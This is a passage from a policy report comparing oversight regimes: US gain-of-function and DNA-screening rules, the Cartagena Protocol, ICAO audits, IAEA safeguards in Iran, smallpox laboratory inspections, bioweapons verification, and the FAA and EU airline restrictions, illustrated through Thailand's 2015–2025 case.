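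The order came one day before a 2024 policy on the same subject was due to take effect. Universities had already prepared for that policy. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

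The United States Government's new policy (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, helping it resist drugs and recreating an extinct agent. Research that could only "potentially" have such an outcome may proceed after a review.

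A scientist applying for a grant must first state in writing whether the work might fall under the policy. If it might, the scientist and a university committee analyse its risks and benefits. If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to prevent the prohibited outcomes. A single federal board then reviews both documents and should make a recommendation within 90 days. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a prohibited outcome must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

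The board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that the policy does not apply to them. Without these audits, a scientist who wrongly makes this statement would avoid the board's review. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences funds for up to five years, and the penalty can apply to the whole institution.

Microbiologists object to the breadth of the categories. Their professional society, the American Society for Microbiology, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the vague wording will confuse people, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary,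 *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

Critics are right that the wording is unclear. Researchers often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test a vaccine, which changes the range of hosts the virus can infect. Government funding then depends on whether the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and experts may disagree about that. The drafters deliberately replaced a list of pathogens with a definition based on risk. A list would have been clearer, but it would have missed any dangerous organism that nobody had thought to include.

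The policy does not prohibit privately funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must look for such research and report it every year, even when the funding comes from elsewhere. The government only "strongly encourages" institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures, and acknowledges in a footnote that stopping the research everywhere would require new legislation. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, including designing new organisms on a computer, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

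Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. Projects that the 2025 order suspended remain suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, had welcomed parts of the order but warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that it threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics. The delay has increased the harm to that research.

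NIH is also replacing its 1976 Guidelines, which can apply to a fairly harmless bacterium with an added gene but not to a natural strain of tuberculosis. The draft that NIH (2026) published in August would also cover natural pathogens and toxins, and would still apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH money. In it, NIH asks whether risk groups are still a useful starting point for assessing risk, the same question that WHO faced in 2020.

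The draft loosens some rules for low-risk work, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). One committee member could approve certain experiments for the whole committee, and laboratories would no longer need NIH's agreement to use less containment for a less dangerous organism. In return, institutions would have to post all incident reports on a public website, even those about minor incidents. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy will take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version, so the old Guidelines will remain in force until at least spring 2027.

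On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy on synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a pathogen without obtaining a sample. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. A federal standards institute will test the screening tools. The full requirements apply from October 2027. The policy does not cover private buyers, and suppliers who serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the requirement to the whole market.

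Funding conditions are quick to introduce, and they can apply to foreign laboratories that want American money. But they affect only those who need the money, so they cover a smaller share of the research as private companies do more of it.

### The collapse at Cartagena

Modified crops gave governments a stronger reason to write a treaty, because seeds cross borders in large quantities and can spread once planted. The Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992 required its parties to consider a protocol on modified organisms. Negotiations began in 1996, the year American farmers started planting modified soybeans on a large scale.

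Delegates met in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 to finish the protocol. Most developing countries wanted the right to refuse any modified organism, including grain for food. The Miami Group of six exporting countries (Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay) opposed this. They feared that every shipload of maize or soybeans would need separate approval, and that importers would use safety as an excuse to protect their own farmers. They also wanted the protocol to leave World Trade Organization (WTO) rules intact. The other groups backed a last-minute compromise, but the Miami Group rejected it and the talks collapsed.

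The United States had never ratified the parent convention, so it could not join any protocol to it, but as a leading exporter it still had great influence over the text. Governments resumed the talks and adopted the Cartagena Protocol in Montreal on 29 January 2000. Exporters gained a lighter procedure for commodities, and importers gained the right to act on incomplete evidence. The negotiators left the conflict with trade law unresolved. The preamble says both that the Protocol does not change rights under existing agreements and that it is not subordinate to them.

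### Advance informed agreement

An importing country can examine and refuse a first shipment through a procedure called "advance informed agreement". Suppose a company in Brazil wants to sell a new insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in Kenya. Brazil must notify the Kenyan authority in writing or require the company to do so. The notice describes the modification, the intended use and the risks.

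Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will follow its own law or the Protocol's procedure. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, it must approve the seed, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. Days spent waiting for information do not count toward the 270. Kenya must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, but it can require the exporter to carry out the assessment and pay for it. It can later change its decision if new scientific evidence appears, and must then explain its reasons within 30 days. An exporter with new evidence can also request a review, and Kenya must respond within 90 days.

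If Kenya misses a deadline, the company is still not allowed to ship the seed. Under ICAO's procedure, by contrast, silence counts as acceptance. The Protocol's rule protects countries with few trained officials, because an exporter cannot gain entry by overwhelming them with applications. It also means a small or reluctant authority can delay a useful crop indefinitely without refusing it.

The procedure does not apply to organisms in transit or to those meant for contained use, such as a modified virus being shipped to a sealed laboratory. The Protocol also excludes most human medicines. It therefore does little to fill the gap in international rules for pathogen laboratories.

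### Precaution and trade

Article 10 allows a country to restrict an import to avoid or minimise possible harm, even if the extent of that harm is scientifically uncertain. This is a version of the precautionary principle. Supporters argue that ecological damage may take years to appear and may be irreversible, since nobody can recall a gene that has spread through wild plants. Opponents reply that science can never prove complete safety, so a government could use the clause to justify almost any ban. WTO rules also allow governments to restrict food imports on incomplete evidence, but require them to seek more evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

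A WTO panel dealt with this tension in 2006, after the United States, Canada and Argentina complained that the EU was holding up approvals of modified crops. The EU cited the Protocol in its defence, but the panel declined to apply it because the three complainants were not parties to it. The panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals. Importing countries therefore cannot rely on the Protocol in a trade dispute with an exporter that has not joined it.

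Most modified crops in international trade are soybeans and maize shipped as commodities for food, animal feed or processing, and these follow lighter rules. A country that approves such a crop for its own market must inform the others within 15 days through an online register, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Other countries can then restrict imports under their own laws, but the exporter does not have to notify each of them and wait. A single ship may carry the harvests of hundreds of farms, and if its contents are uncertain, the shipping documents only have to identify the cargo as one that "may contain" modified organisms.

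The distinction between seed and food depends on how the buyer intends to use the grain, but maize sold as food can still grow if planted. Small farmers in Mexico, where maize originated, sometimes plant grain that merchants imported as food. This is probably one way modified genes reached traditional Mexican varieties. The lighter rule made agreement possible, but it left out many of the living organisms that cross borders.

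Uruguay later joined the Protocol, but the United States, Canada, Argentina and Australia, all large exporters, have not. A Canadian company that wants to sell seed in Kenya still has to obey Kenyan law, which limits the effect of their absence on the seed trade. The Protocol gave many importing countries a model for such laws. However, exporting countries outside the Protocol do not have to give other governments the notices and information it requires, and its rules on shipping documents do not bind them at home.

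### Liability for damage

The negotiators also could not agree on who should pay if a modified organism caused harm. Article 27 required the parties to work on the subject and try to finish within four years of their first meeting, in 2004. Developing countries mostly wanted binding international rules on compensation, while exporters and seed companies preferred to leave it to national courts.

The result was the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, adopted in October 2010 and in force since March 2018. It covers significant damage to biodiversity, including resulting risks to human health. A country must require whoever controls the organism, such as the developer or importer, to report the damage, assess it and take reasonable measures to limit or repair it. If they do nothing, the government can do the work and recover the cost from them.

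The treaty does not create an international court or compensation fund. Each country decides whether a farmer can sue for lost crops, and may limit how much a company has to pay. The treaty has just over fifty parties, less than a third as many as the Cartagena Protocol.

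## How compliance is checked

The Cartagena Protocol relies mainly on governments to report on their own compliance. ICAO sends auditors to examine whether a government supervises its airlines properly, while the IAEA sends safeguards inspectors to measure uranium and plutonium. WHO regularly inspects the two laboratories that hold smallpox virus.

### ICAO's audits of governments

For its first half-century, ICAO relied on states to report where their practices differed from its standards. In June 1994 its Council began offering assessments to states that requested them, and kept the findings strictly confidential. *Implications of Transparency in the International Civil Aviation Organization* (Blumenkron, 2009) reports that 45 of these assessments revealed an alarming gap between what governments had told ICAO and what they were doing. In 1998 the Assembly responded by making audits compulsory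 for every member from 1 January 1999.

The first audits covered only pilot licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. From 2005 they covered all the annexes that deal with safety, in a six-year cycle. Since January 2013 ICAO has monitored states continuously. Governments update their information online, and ICAO decides where to send auditors based on traffic, earlier results and progress in correcting faults.

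Auditors assess eight "critical elements" of a state's safety oversight. The first five concern the system the state has set up, and the last three concern whether it uses that system. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives the average score for each element at the end of 2024.

| Critical element | What the state needs | World average |
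|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, sites and records | 78% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules that match ICAO's | 75% |
| 3. State system | An aviation authority with enough staff and money | 73% |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and regular training for inspectors | 63% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and transport | 72% |
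| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they start operating | 74% |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections after they have started | 63% |
| 8. Resolving safety issues | A system for correcting faults, with penalties if necessary | 57% |

To assess these elements, auditors work through a standard list of "protocol questions", which numbered 790 in the 2020 edition. The government has to prove its case. If it cannot produce enough evidence on a question, the auditors issue a finding and mark the answer "not satisfactory". The effective implementation score is then:

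effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country because it does not design or build aircraft. If auditors accept its answers to 483 of the other 700, it scores 69 per cent. If it later proves that it has corrected 35 of the faults, its score rises to 74 per cent. Every question counts equally, so a missing procedure can lower the score as much as a missing team of inspectors. ICAO partly corrects for this by calculating a separate score for "priority" questions, those that most affect flight safety.

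In the 2005–2010 cycle, which Blumenkron describes, ICAO notified a government a year before an audit. The government filled in a questionnaire and checklists, and a team came to verify the answers. A year's notice would ruin a search for hidden uranium, but it matters less in an aviation audit because a government with no inspectors can hardly recruit and train enough in twelve months. The team's interim report followed within 90 days. The government then had 60 days to submit a corrective action plan, which set out what it would do about each finding and by when.

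A state's score rises only after ICAO verifies that the state has corrected the fault; a plan to correct it is not enough. ICAO checks this by sending another team or, for documents such as regulations, by reviewing the evidence from its headquarters. Rosenkrans (2007), in *Leading a Quest for Transparency*, notes that ICAO did not accept a proposal to study the feasibility of a correction in place of the correction itself.

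Some faults are too urgent for this timetable. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a state creates an immediate risk to international aviation by letting someone keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements. For example, an authority might have certified an airline without checking that the airline can maintain its aircraft. Under a procedure the Council approved in 2006, ICAO had to notify the government within 15 days of the visit and tell all other members if the problem persisted. By April 2008, six states had unresolved concerns.

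The audits assess whether a government would notice if an airline stopped being well run, and do not cover the airlines themselves. A country with a weak regulator may still have a well-run airline. ICAO warns that even a significant safety concern does not necessarily mean that a particular aircraft or airline is unsafe, and refers travellers to the advice of national authorities.

### What the scores show

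By January 2025 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states, and those 187 oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. The average score rose from 62 per cent in 2014 to 69 per cent in 2024, and ICAO reported the same rounded figure for 2025. States scored highest on airworthiness, at 82.5 per cent, and lowest on accident investigation, at 56 per cent. Many lack the laws, money and staff to investigate a crash.

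Governments find it easier to write rules than to apply them. In western and central Africa, the average score at the end of 2024 was 83 per cent for legislation but 36 per cent for resolving safety issues. Over ten years, the first had risen by 15 points and the second by only 7. A country can adapt another country's aviation law fairly quickly, whereas inspectors need salaries every year and political support when they ground an airline. An overall score can therefore hide the weaknesses that matter most to passengers.

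ICAO compared successive audits of the same countries between 2014 and 2024. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the net improvement as a sign that the audits work. Scores changed so much in both directions, however, that old results may be unreliable. ICAO carried out almost 100 audits and other activities in the three years to 2024, and postponed ten at the request of the states.

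### How states came to accept publication

When ICAO's Assembly made audits compulsory in 1998, governments disagreed about who should see the results. European and North American states wanted ICAO to release more information. A group of 53 African states supported compulsory audits but expected the findings to stay confidential, and asked for technical help to correct faults. The Assembly called for "greater transparency" without defining it, and urged members to use the results only for safety.

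ICAO then gradually shared its audit results more widely. By 2002 every member government could read summaries of the audits on a secure website. In 2004 France's representative on the Council complained that a growing number of states were not carrying out their corrective plans, and proposed publishing the reports in full. Part of the argument was that governments recognise each other's certificates, so each needs information to judge whether foreign certificates meet ICAO's minimum. The Assembly agreed that year to give all governments the full reports. ICAO was still not ready to inform the public. In November 2004, according to Rosenkrans, its Air Navigation Commission rejected a proposal to name 36 states that had made little progress.

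Deaths in accidents on scheduled flights rose from 203 in 2004 to 713 in 2005. In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal and agreed that states should let ICAO publish their audit results by 23 March 2008. African governments had wanted to share the reports only with other governments, and Latin American ones feared that competitors would misuse them. Publication still required each state's consent, but ICAO would name any state that withheld it.

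By the end of 2006, 87 of the 189 members had consented. On 28 March 2008 ICAO named the six that still had not: Iran, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Sierra Leone, Swaziland and Zimbabwe. Less than four months later, every audited state had consented. Naming the holdouts probably helped, since refusing made a government look as if it had something to hide.

States that agreed to publish their audit results did not always publish them in full. AeroSafety World (2008) reported that a state could publish either its final report or a one-page chart that graded each critical element from 1 to 10. Of the 28 states whose latest results were online, 14 had published only the chart. Another 47 states, including Britain, France and Japan, had chosen to do the same. Indonesia posted all 272 pages of its report, which showed that it had failed to implement 45 per cent of what ICAO required, compared with an average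 of 40 per cent among audited states at the time.

ICAO's approach suggests that governments will accept publication of their results if it is phased in and applies to every country. Reaching that point took ten years from the first compulsory rules, even though poor results could already affect an airline's access to foreign markets. Nuclear safety reviews lack that commercial pressure and still leave much of the decision about publication to the country under review.

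### IAEA safeguards

Safeguards inspectors have to allow for a government that is deceiving them, so they rely on physical measurement. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. For each accounting period, inspectors check a state's declarations against the following balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

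If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should have 520 left. If inspectors find 517, the missing 3 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, may be a measurement error, or may have gone to a secret workshop.

Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras because measuring everything again at each visit would take too long. If a seal is intact and the recordings show nothing suspicious, they can rely on their earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge".

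The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The threshold is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment for use in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235. Critics argue that skilled designers could make a bomb with less.

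Measurement errors limit what accounting can detect. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting works much better for fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, than for liquids and powders that flow through a large plant.

Even perfect accounts of nuclear material cover only what a state has declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and accounted for the reactor fuel there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly in buildings on the same site that inspectors did not routinely enter. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access.

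In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must also report on activities such as uranium mining, enrichment research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby. The state may cover or restrict access to sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

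The protocol is voluntary, but more than 140 countries have brought it into force. It makes a hidden programme harder to run, because the country has to conceal its supplies, workshops and waste as well as its uranium, though inspectors still cannot search a country at will. Without the protocol, the IAEA can usually conclude only that a country's declared material remains in peaceful use. The agency publishes its overall conclusions every year and sends its detailed reports on individual countries to governments.

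### Inspection in Iran

Safeguards also depend on continued access, which inspectors have largely lost in Iran since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Iran passed a law the next month barring inspectors from nuclear sites unless its Supreme National Security Council approves. A framework agreed in Cairo in September was meant to bring inspectors back, and by November they had inspected many of the undamaged facilities, according to a statement to the IAEA's board (IAEA, 2025). *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the board then urged Iran to comply fully and account for its enriched uranium, and that Iran cancelled the agreement on restoring safeguards at the bombed sites.

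The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that the interim peace accord Washington and Tehran reached in June gave inspectors access, but Iranian officials indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal (Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that the inspectors' first task would be to check whether their seals were intact and whether any material was missing.

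The International Atomic Energy Agency's only inspections in Iran in the quarter before its board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). The agency last recorded 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which inspectors should normally verify every month but have not been able to. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. They were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency does not know exactly where it is, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

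Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the American president threatens further attacks, and it wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. The inspections proposed in the Baruch Plan raised similar fears in 1946. The Western governments on the board reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit and accuse Iran of stonewalling. Satellite images showed regular activity at the bombed sites early in 2026, but inspectors could not tell from them what it was (Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). If inspectors return and find less uranium than they recorded, they may struggle to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in another building.

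### The two smallpox laboratories

WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and governments agreed to keep the remaining virus at two laboratories, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other at the Vector institute near Novosibirsk, Russia. WHO normally sends biosafety specialists to inspect each laboratory every two years. They examine how staff store the virus, control entry, maintain the ventilation and protective suits, and prepare for accidents. A separate WHO committee reviews proposals for research with the virus.

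The inspections depend on World Health Assembly resolutions and the cooperation of the two governments. A 2007 resolution asked WHO to publish the inspection reports after removing sensitive scientific and security details. The system is easier to run than most because it covers two known sites and both countries want to show they can be trusted with the virus.

Inspectors can judge how well these laboratories protect their collections, but they cannot rule out that another laboratory has the virus. In July 2014, a worker clearing out a storage room on the NIH campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus.

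### The failed bioweapons protocol

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would have declared their most relevant sites, such as biodefence centres, maximum-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected sites from those declared and investigated suspected violations.

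On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol and said no redrafting would fix it. The US government argued that the protocol would not detect cheating, because the fermenters that produce vaccines can also produce weapons and a small secret plant would never appear on a list of declared sites. A clean inspection might give false reassurance. American officials also feared that visits would reveal weaknesses in the country's biological defences and expose drug companies' trade secrets.

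Supporters, including most European governments, thought declarations and visits would make cheating riskier, even if they could not guarantee detection, because a country would have to keep a false story consistent for years. The chemical industry had already accepted international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Britain and other countries had held trial visits at biological facilities and concluded that inspectors could work without learning commercial secrets.

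An American experiment supports part of the US case. Around 1999 a Pentagon agency tested whether terrorists could build a germ-production plant from equipment on the open market without anyone noticing. It built a small one in Nevada and found that they could. But the project also suggests why officials disliked the idea of declaring biodefence work to foreigners.

Iraq provides evidence that inspections can uncover a biological weapons programme. In the mid-1990s, UN inspectors discovered that the country had imported many tonnes more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not explain the difference and admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons. However, the inspectors needed four years, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed after a war. Visits under the protocol would have been much less intrusive.

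The other parties did not continue without the United States, and the negotiations collapsed. In December 2022 the parties created a working group to strengthen the convention, whose subjects included verification. Two years later its members could not agree even on a modest package that included new bodies for scientific advice and cooperation. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but did not explain how the system would work. The parties are due to hold their next review conference by the end of 2027. For now, they rely mainly on annual information forms, which many governments do not submit.

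### What inspectors can check reliably

| System | What is inspected | By whom | Access | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO audits | The national aviation authority | ICAO's audit teams | Compulsory, but arranged with the government | Scores; the full report if the state agrees |
| IAEA safeguards | Declared nuclear material | IAEA inspectors | A treaty right to visit declared sites | Yearly overall conclusions |
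| Additional Protocol | Related activities and signs of undeclared ones | IAEA inspectors | More sites, at short notice | Yearly overall conclusions |
| WHO smallpox visits | Two laboratories | WHO's specialists | By agreement, normally every two years | Reports without sensitive details |
| Bioweapons protocol (never adopted) | Declared biological sites | A new organisation | Random visits and special investigations | None |

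Nuclear material is unusually easy to inspect. It is scarce, inspectors can weigh it and detect its radiation, and a country needs large specialised plants to make it usable in a bomb. It also does not multiply. If inspectors count ten sealed drums in January and the same ten in June, with the seals intact, they can conclude that the material in those drums has not been removed.

Pathogens offer inspectors almost none of these advantages. A laboratory can grow a large stock from a trace and destroy it within hours, so inspectors learn little from the amount in the freezer on the day they visit. The equipment is common and has legitimate uses. Inspectors do better when they look for the bulky supplies a weapons programme would need, such as the nutrients Iraq imported, but small programmes need much less of them.

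Government oversight of airlines falls between these extremes. Auditors can easily confirm that a law exists, that an authority employs forty inspectors, or that those inspectors visited an airline last year. They have more difficulty judging from records whether the inspectors would recognise a dangerous maintenance practice or dare to report it. ICAO can tolerate this weakness better than the IAEA can. Most aviation authorities have little reason to fake good oversight, since doing so would not make their own country's passengers any safer.

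## How states are pressed to comply

ICAO can find in an audit that a government barely supervises its airlines, but it cannot fine the government or ground the aircraft. It publishes the results, puts a red flag on any significant safety concern that the state does not fix quickly, and looks for ways to help. Most of the pressure comes from other governments, which can refuse to let the state's airlines use their airports. In nuclear power, the European Union got eight old reactors closed by making closure a condition of membership, which the Convention on Nuclear Safety could not have done.

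### The American ratings

On 25 January 1990 Avianca flight 52, arriving from Colombia, ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The crash led American officials to ask how well other governments supervised the airlines that flew to the United States, and in August 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing that supervision. Its inspectors visit the foreign regulator, read its records, talk to the airlines it oversees and compare its work with ICAO's standards, not American regulations.

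The FAA's *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994) reports that two-thirds of the first 30 or so regulators assessed fell short in some way. Many improved after private talks, but several did not, and the FAA decided to publish its ratings so that travellers could take them into account.

There are now two ratings: Category 1 for countries whose oversight meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 for those whose oversight does not. The FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000) sets out the Category 2 restrictions. Airlines from Category 2 countries that already fly to the United States may continue at the same level under closer surveillance, but may not expand or change their services. Those with no American flights may not start any. Both can avoid these limits by hiring an aircraft and crew from a properly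 supervised airline in a Category 1 country. American airlines must also stop selling seats on Category 2 partners' flights under their own flight numbers, a practice called code-sharing.

According to the lawyers Huttler, Mullick and colleagues, the FAA found in 2009 that India had too few qualified inspectors. India avoided a downgrade then by announcing that it would hire many more, but it left several posts vacant and borrowed inspectors from the airlines. The FAA downgraded India on 31 January 2014. United and American ended their code-sharing with Jet Airways, Air India could not put new Boeing aircraft on its American routes, and Singapore increased its inspections of Indian aircraft. The airlines lost business even though the FAA had assessed the regulator, not them. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

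The FAA reported in the Federal Register (2022) that 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 and cited this as evidence that the programme works. Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program* later reported 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2. The improvement since 1994 is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. The FAA rates only countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or code-share with American partners. It also removes a country from the list after four years of inactivity, so a failing country that gives up on the American market is eventually no longer counted.

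The FAA has also had trouble deciding how early to act. In September 2022 it announced that it would freeze a country's services as soon as the agency gave notice of a reassessment on safety grounds, before inspectors reached a conclusion. It suspended that policy in August 2024 after receiving questions about it. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024) proposed a milder step, an asterisk beside the country's Category 1 rating to warn travellers that a reassessment was under way.

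### The European list

The EU has published a list of banned airlines since March 2006. Two years earlier, a plane flown by the Egyptian charter company Flash Airlines crashed off Sharm el-Sheikh with 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline on safety grounds, but the passengers had no easy way of knowing that.

The European Commission decides who goes on the list, with advice from aviation experts in the member states. It can ban an airline completely or limit it to particular aircraft. A full ban is harsher than Category 2 because it stops existing flights as well as new ones. It also applies to airlines that have never flown to Europe, since European tourists might fly with them elsewhere.

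The FAA rates governments and the EU lists airlines, but the two systems overlap in practice. If the European Commission concludes that a regulator is not doing its job, it bans every airline that regulator has certified. Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026) reports 154 airlines on the list in June 2026. According to Europe Sun's *European Commission updates EU Air Safety*, that month's update removed all airlines certified in Kyrgyzstan, in recognition of the country's progress over the past 20 years, and added Air Express Algeria after European experts found serious faults.

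The list also affects airlines through their customers. In a survey published with the update, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book a flight on a listed airline. But only 12 per cent check the list before flying, so much of this effect must depend on news reports and travel companies.

### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015, about ten years after its previous assessment. Auditors found 572 faults and classed 33 as significant safety concerns, according to Bangkok Post's *Airlines eye international expansions*. These 33 mainly involved air operator certificates, the licences that allow companies to run an airline. ICAO made the designation on 20 March and told other governments, but did not put a red flag on its public website until 18 June.

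Japan, China and South Korea restricted Thai airlines before the public announcement. *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety, bans on new flights* (Gecker, 2015) reports that Japan refused new charter flights and any change to scheduled services, including a change of aircraft type. China and South Korea also refused new flights. About 100 charters to Japan were cancelled just before the Thai New Year holiday, and some 30,000 tickets were refunded or changed, according to *China, Japan, S.Korea halt Thai air route expansion on safety concerns* (Jittapong and Dhanananphorn, 2015). The Edge Markets reported that Japan allowed charters again from 11 April to 31 May, which covered the holiday.

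Thailand's transport minister, Prajin Juntong, admitted that the country had struggled for a decade to meet ICAO's standards. He hoped to solve the problem within eight months, but it took thirty. *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017), a timeline by the country's new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), gives the main steps. In October 2015 the government replaced its aviation department with CAAT and moved airports and accident investigation into separate bodies. A subsidiary of the British regulator supplied experts, and French and Japanese officials helped to train inspectors and improve audits.

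In September 2016 CAAT began recertifying from scratch every airline that wanted to fly abroad. It followed ICAO's five-phase procedure, in which the regulator reviews an airline's application and manuals, then inspects its operations, before issuing a certificate. Bangkok Airways qualified first, in February 2017. Only nine airlines had a new certificate by 1 September 2017, when those without one had to stop their international flights. ICAO's team returned later that month to check the corrections, and ICAO removed the red flag on 6 October.

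Meanwhile, the FAA had downgraded Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December 2015. Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025) attributes the downgrade to a shortage of technical officers and problems certifying the transport of hazardous goods. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles service five weeks earlier, so there were no Thai flights to the US to freeze. Huang warned in Business Traveller that the EU might follow with a ban, which would have hurt Thai Airways much more. The EU did not ban any Thai airline when it updated its list that December.

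| Restriction | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's safety concern | 20 March 2015; public from 18 June | 6 October 2017 |
| Japan's freeze on new and changed services | Late March 2015 | October 2017, after a temporary exception for charters in spring 2015 |
| South Korea's curbs on new flights | Late March 2015 | October 2017, after some easing in October 2015 |
| China's refusal of new flights | March 2015 | By October 2017 |
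| FAA Category 2 | 1 December 2015 | 22 April 2025 |

The end dates for the Asian restrictions come from Alan Polivnick, an aviation lawyer who told the Bangkok Post in October 2017 that every restriction except the American ones had been lifted. New flights took longer because each needed approval. Japan's transport ministry, MLIT (2018), approved a daily Bangkok–Tokyo service by the Thai airline NokScoot in April 2018. South Korea made its first exception earlier, allowing Thai AirAsia X a second daily flight from 25 October 2015, according to the Bangkok Post's *Second Incheon flight for TAAX*.

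Thai officials said in 2017 that they would start the process for an FAA audit early in 2018, but the reassessment that restored Thailand's Category 1 rating did not begin until November 2024. CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) says the reassessment produced 36 findings and that Thailand had resolved them all by March 2025. ch-aviation's *US FAA reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025) notes that no airline was flying between Thailand and the United States at the time of the upgrade.

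Thailand satisfied ICAO, and with it the Asian governments, in two and a half years, but took more than nine to satisfy the FAA. The pandemic accounts for some of the delay. The rest is most likely because Thai airlines were losing money in Japan and South Korea and had nothing at stake in the United States.

The episode seems to have made CAAT more cautious. The Nation's *CAAT suspends international flights for Nok Air* (2025) reports that the regulator stopped the Thai airline's international flights over safety failings shortly before ICAO's next audit, due to begin on 27 August 2025.

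### Mexico's two years in Category 2

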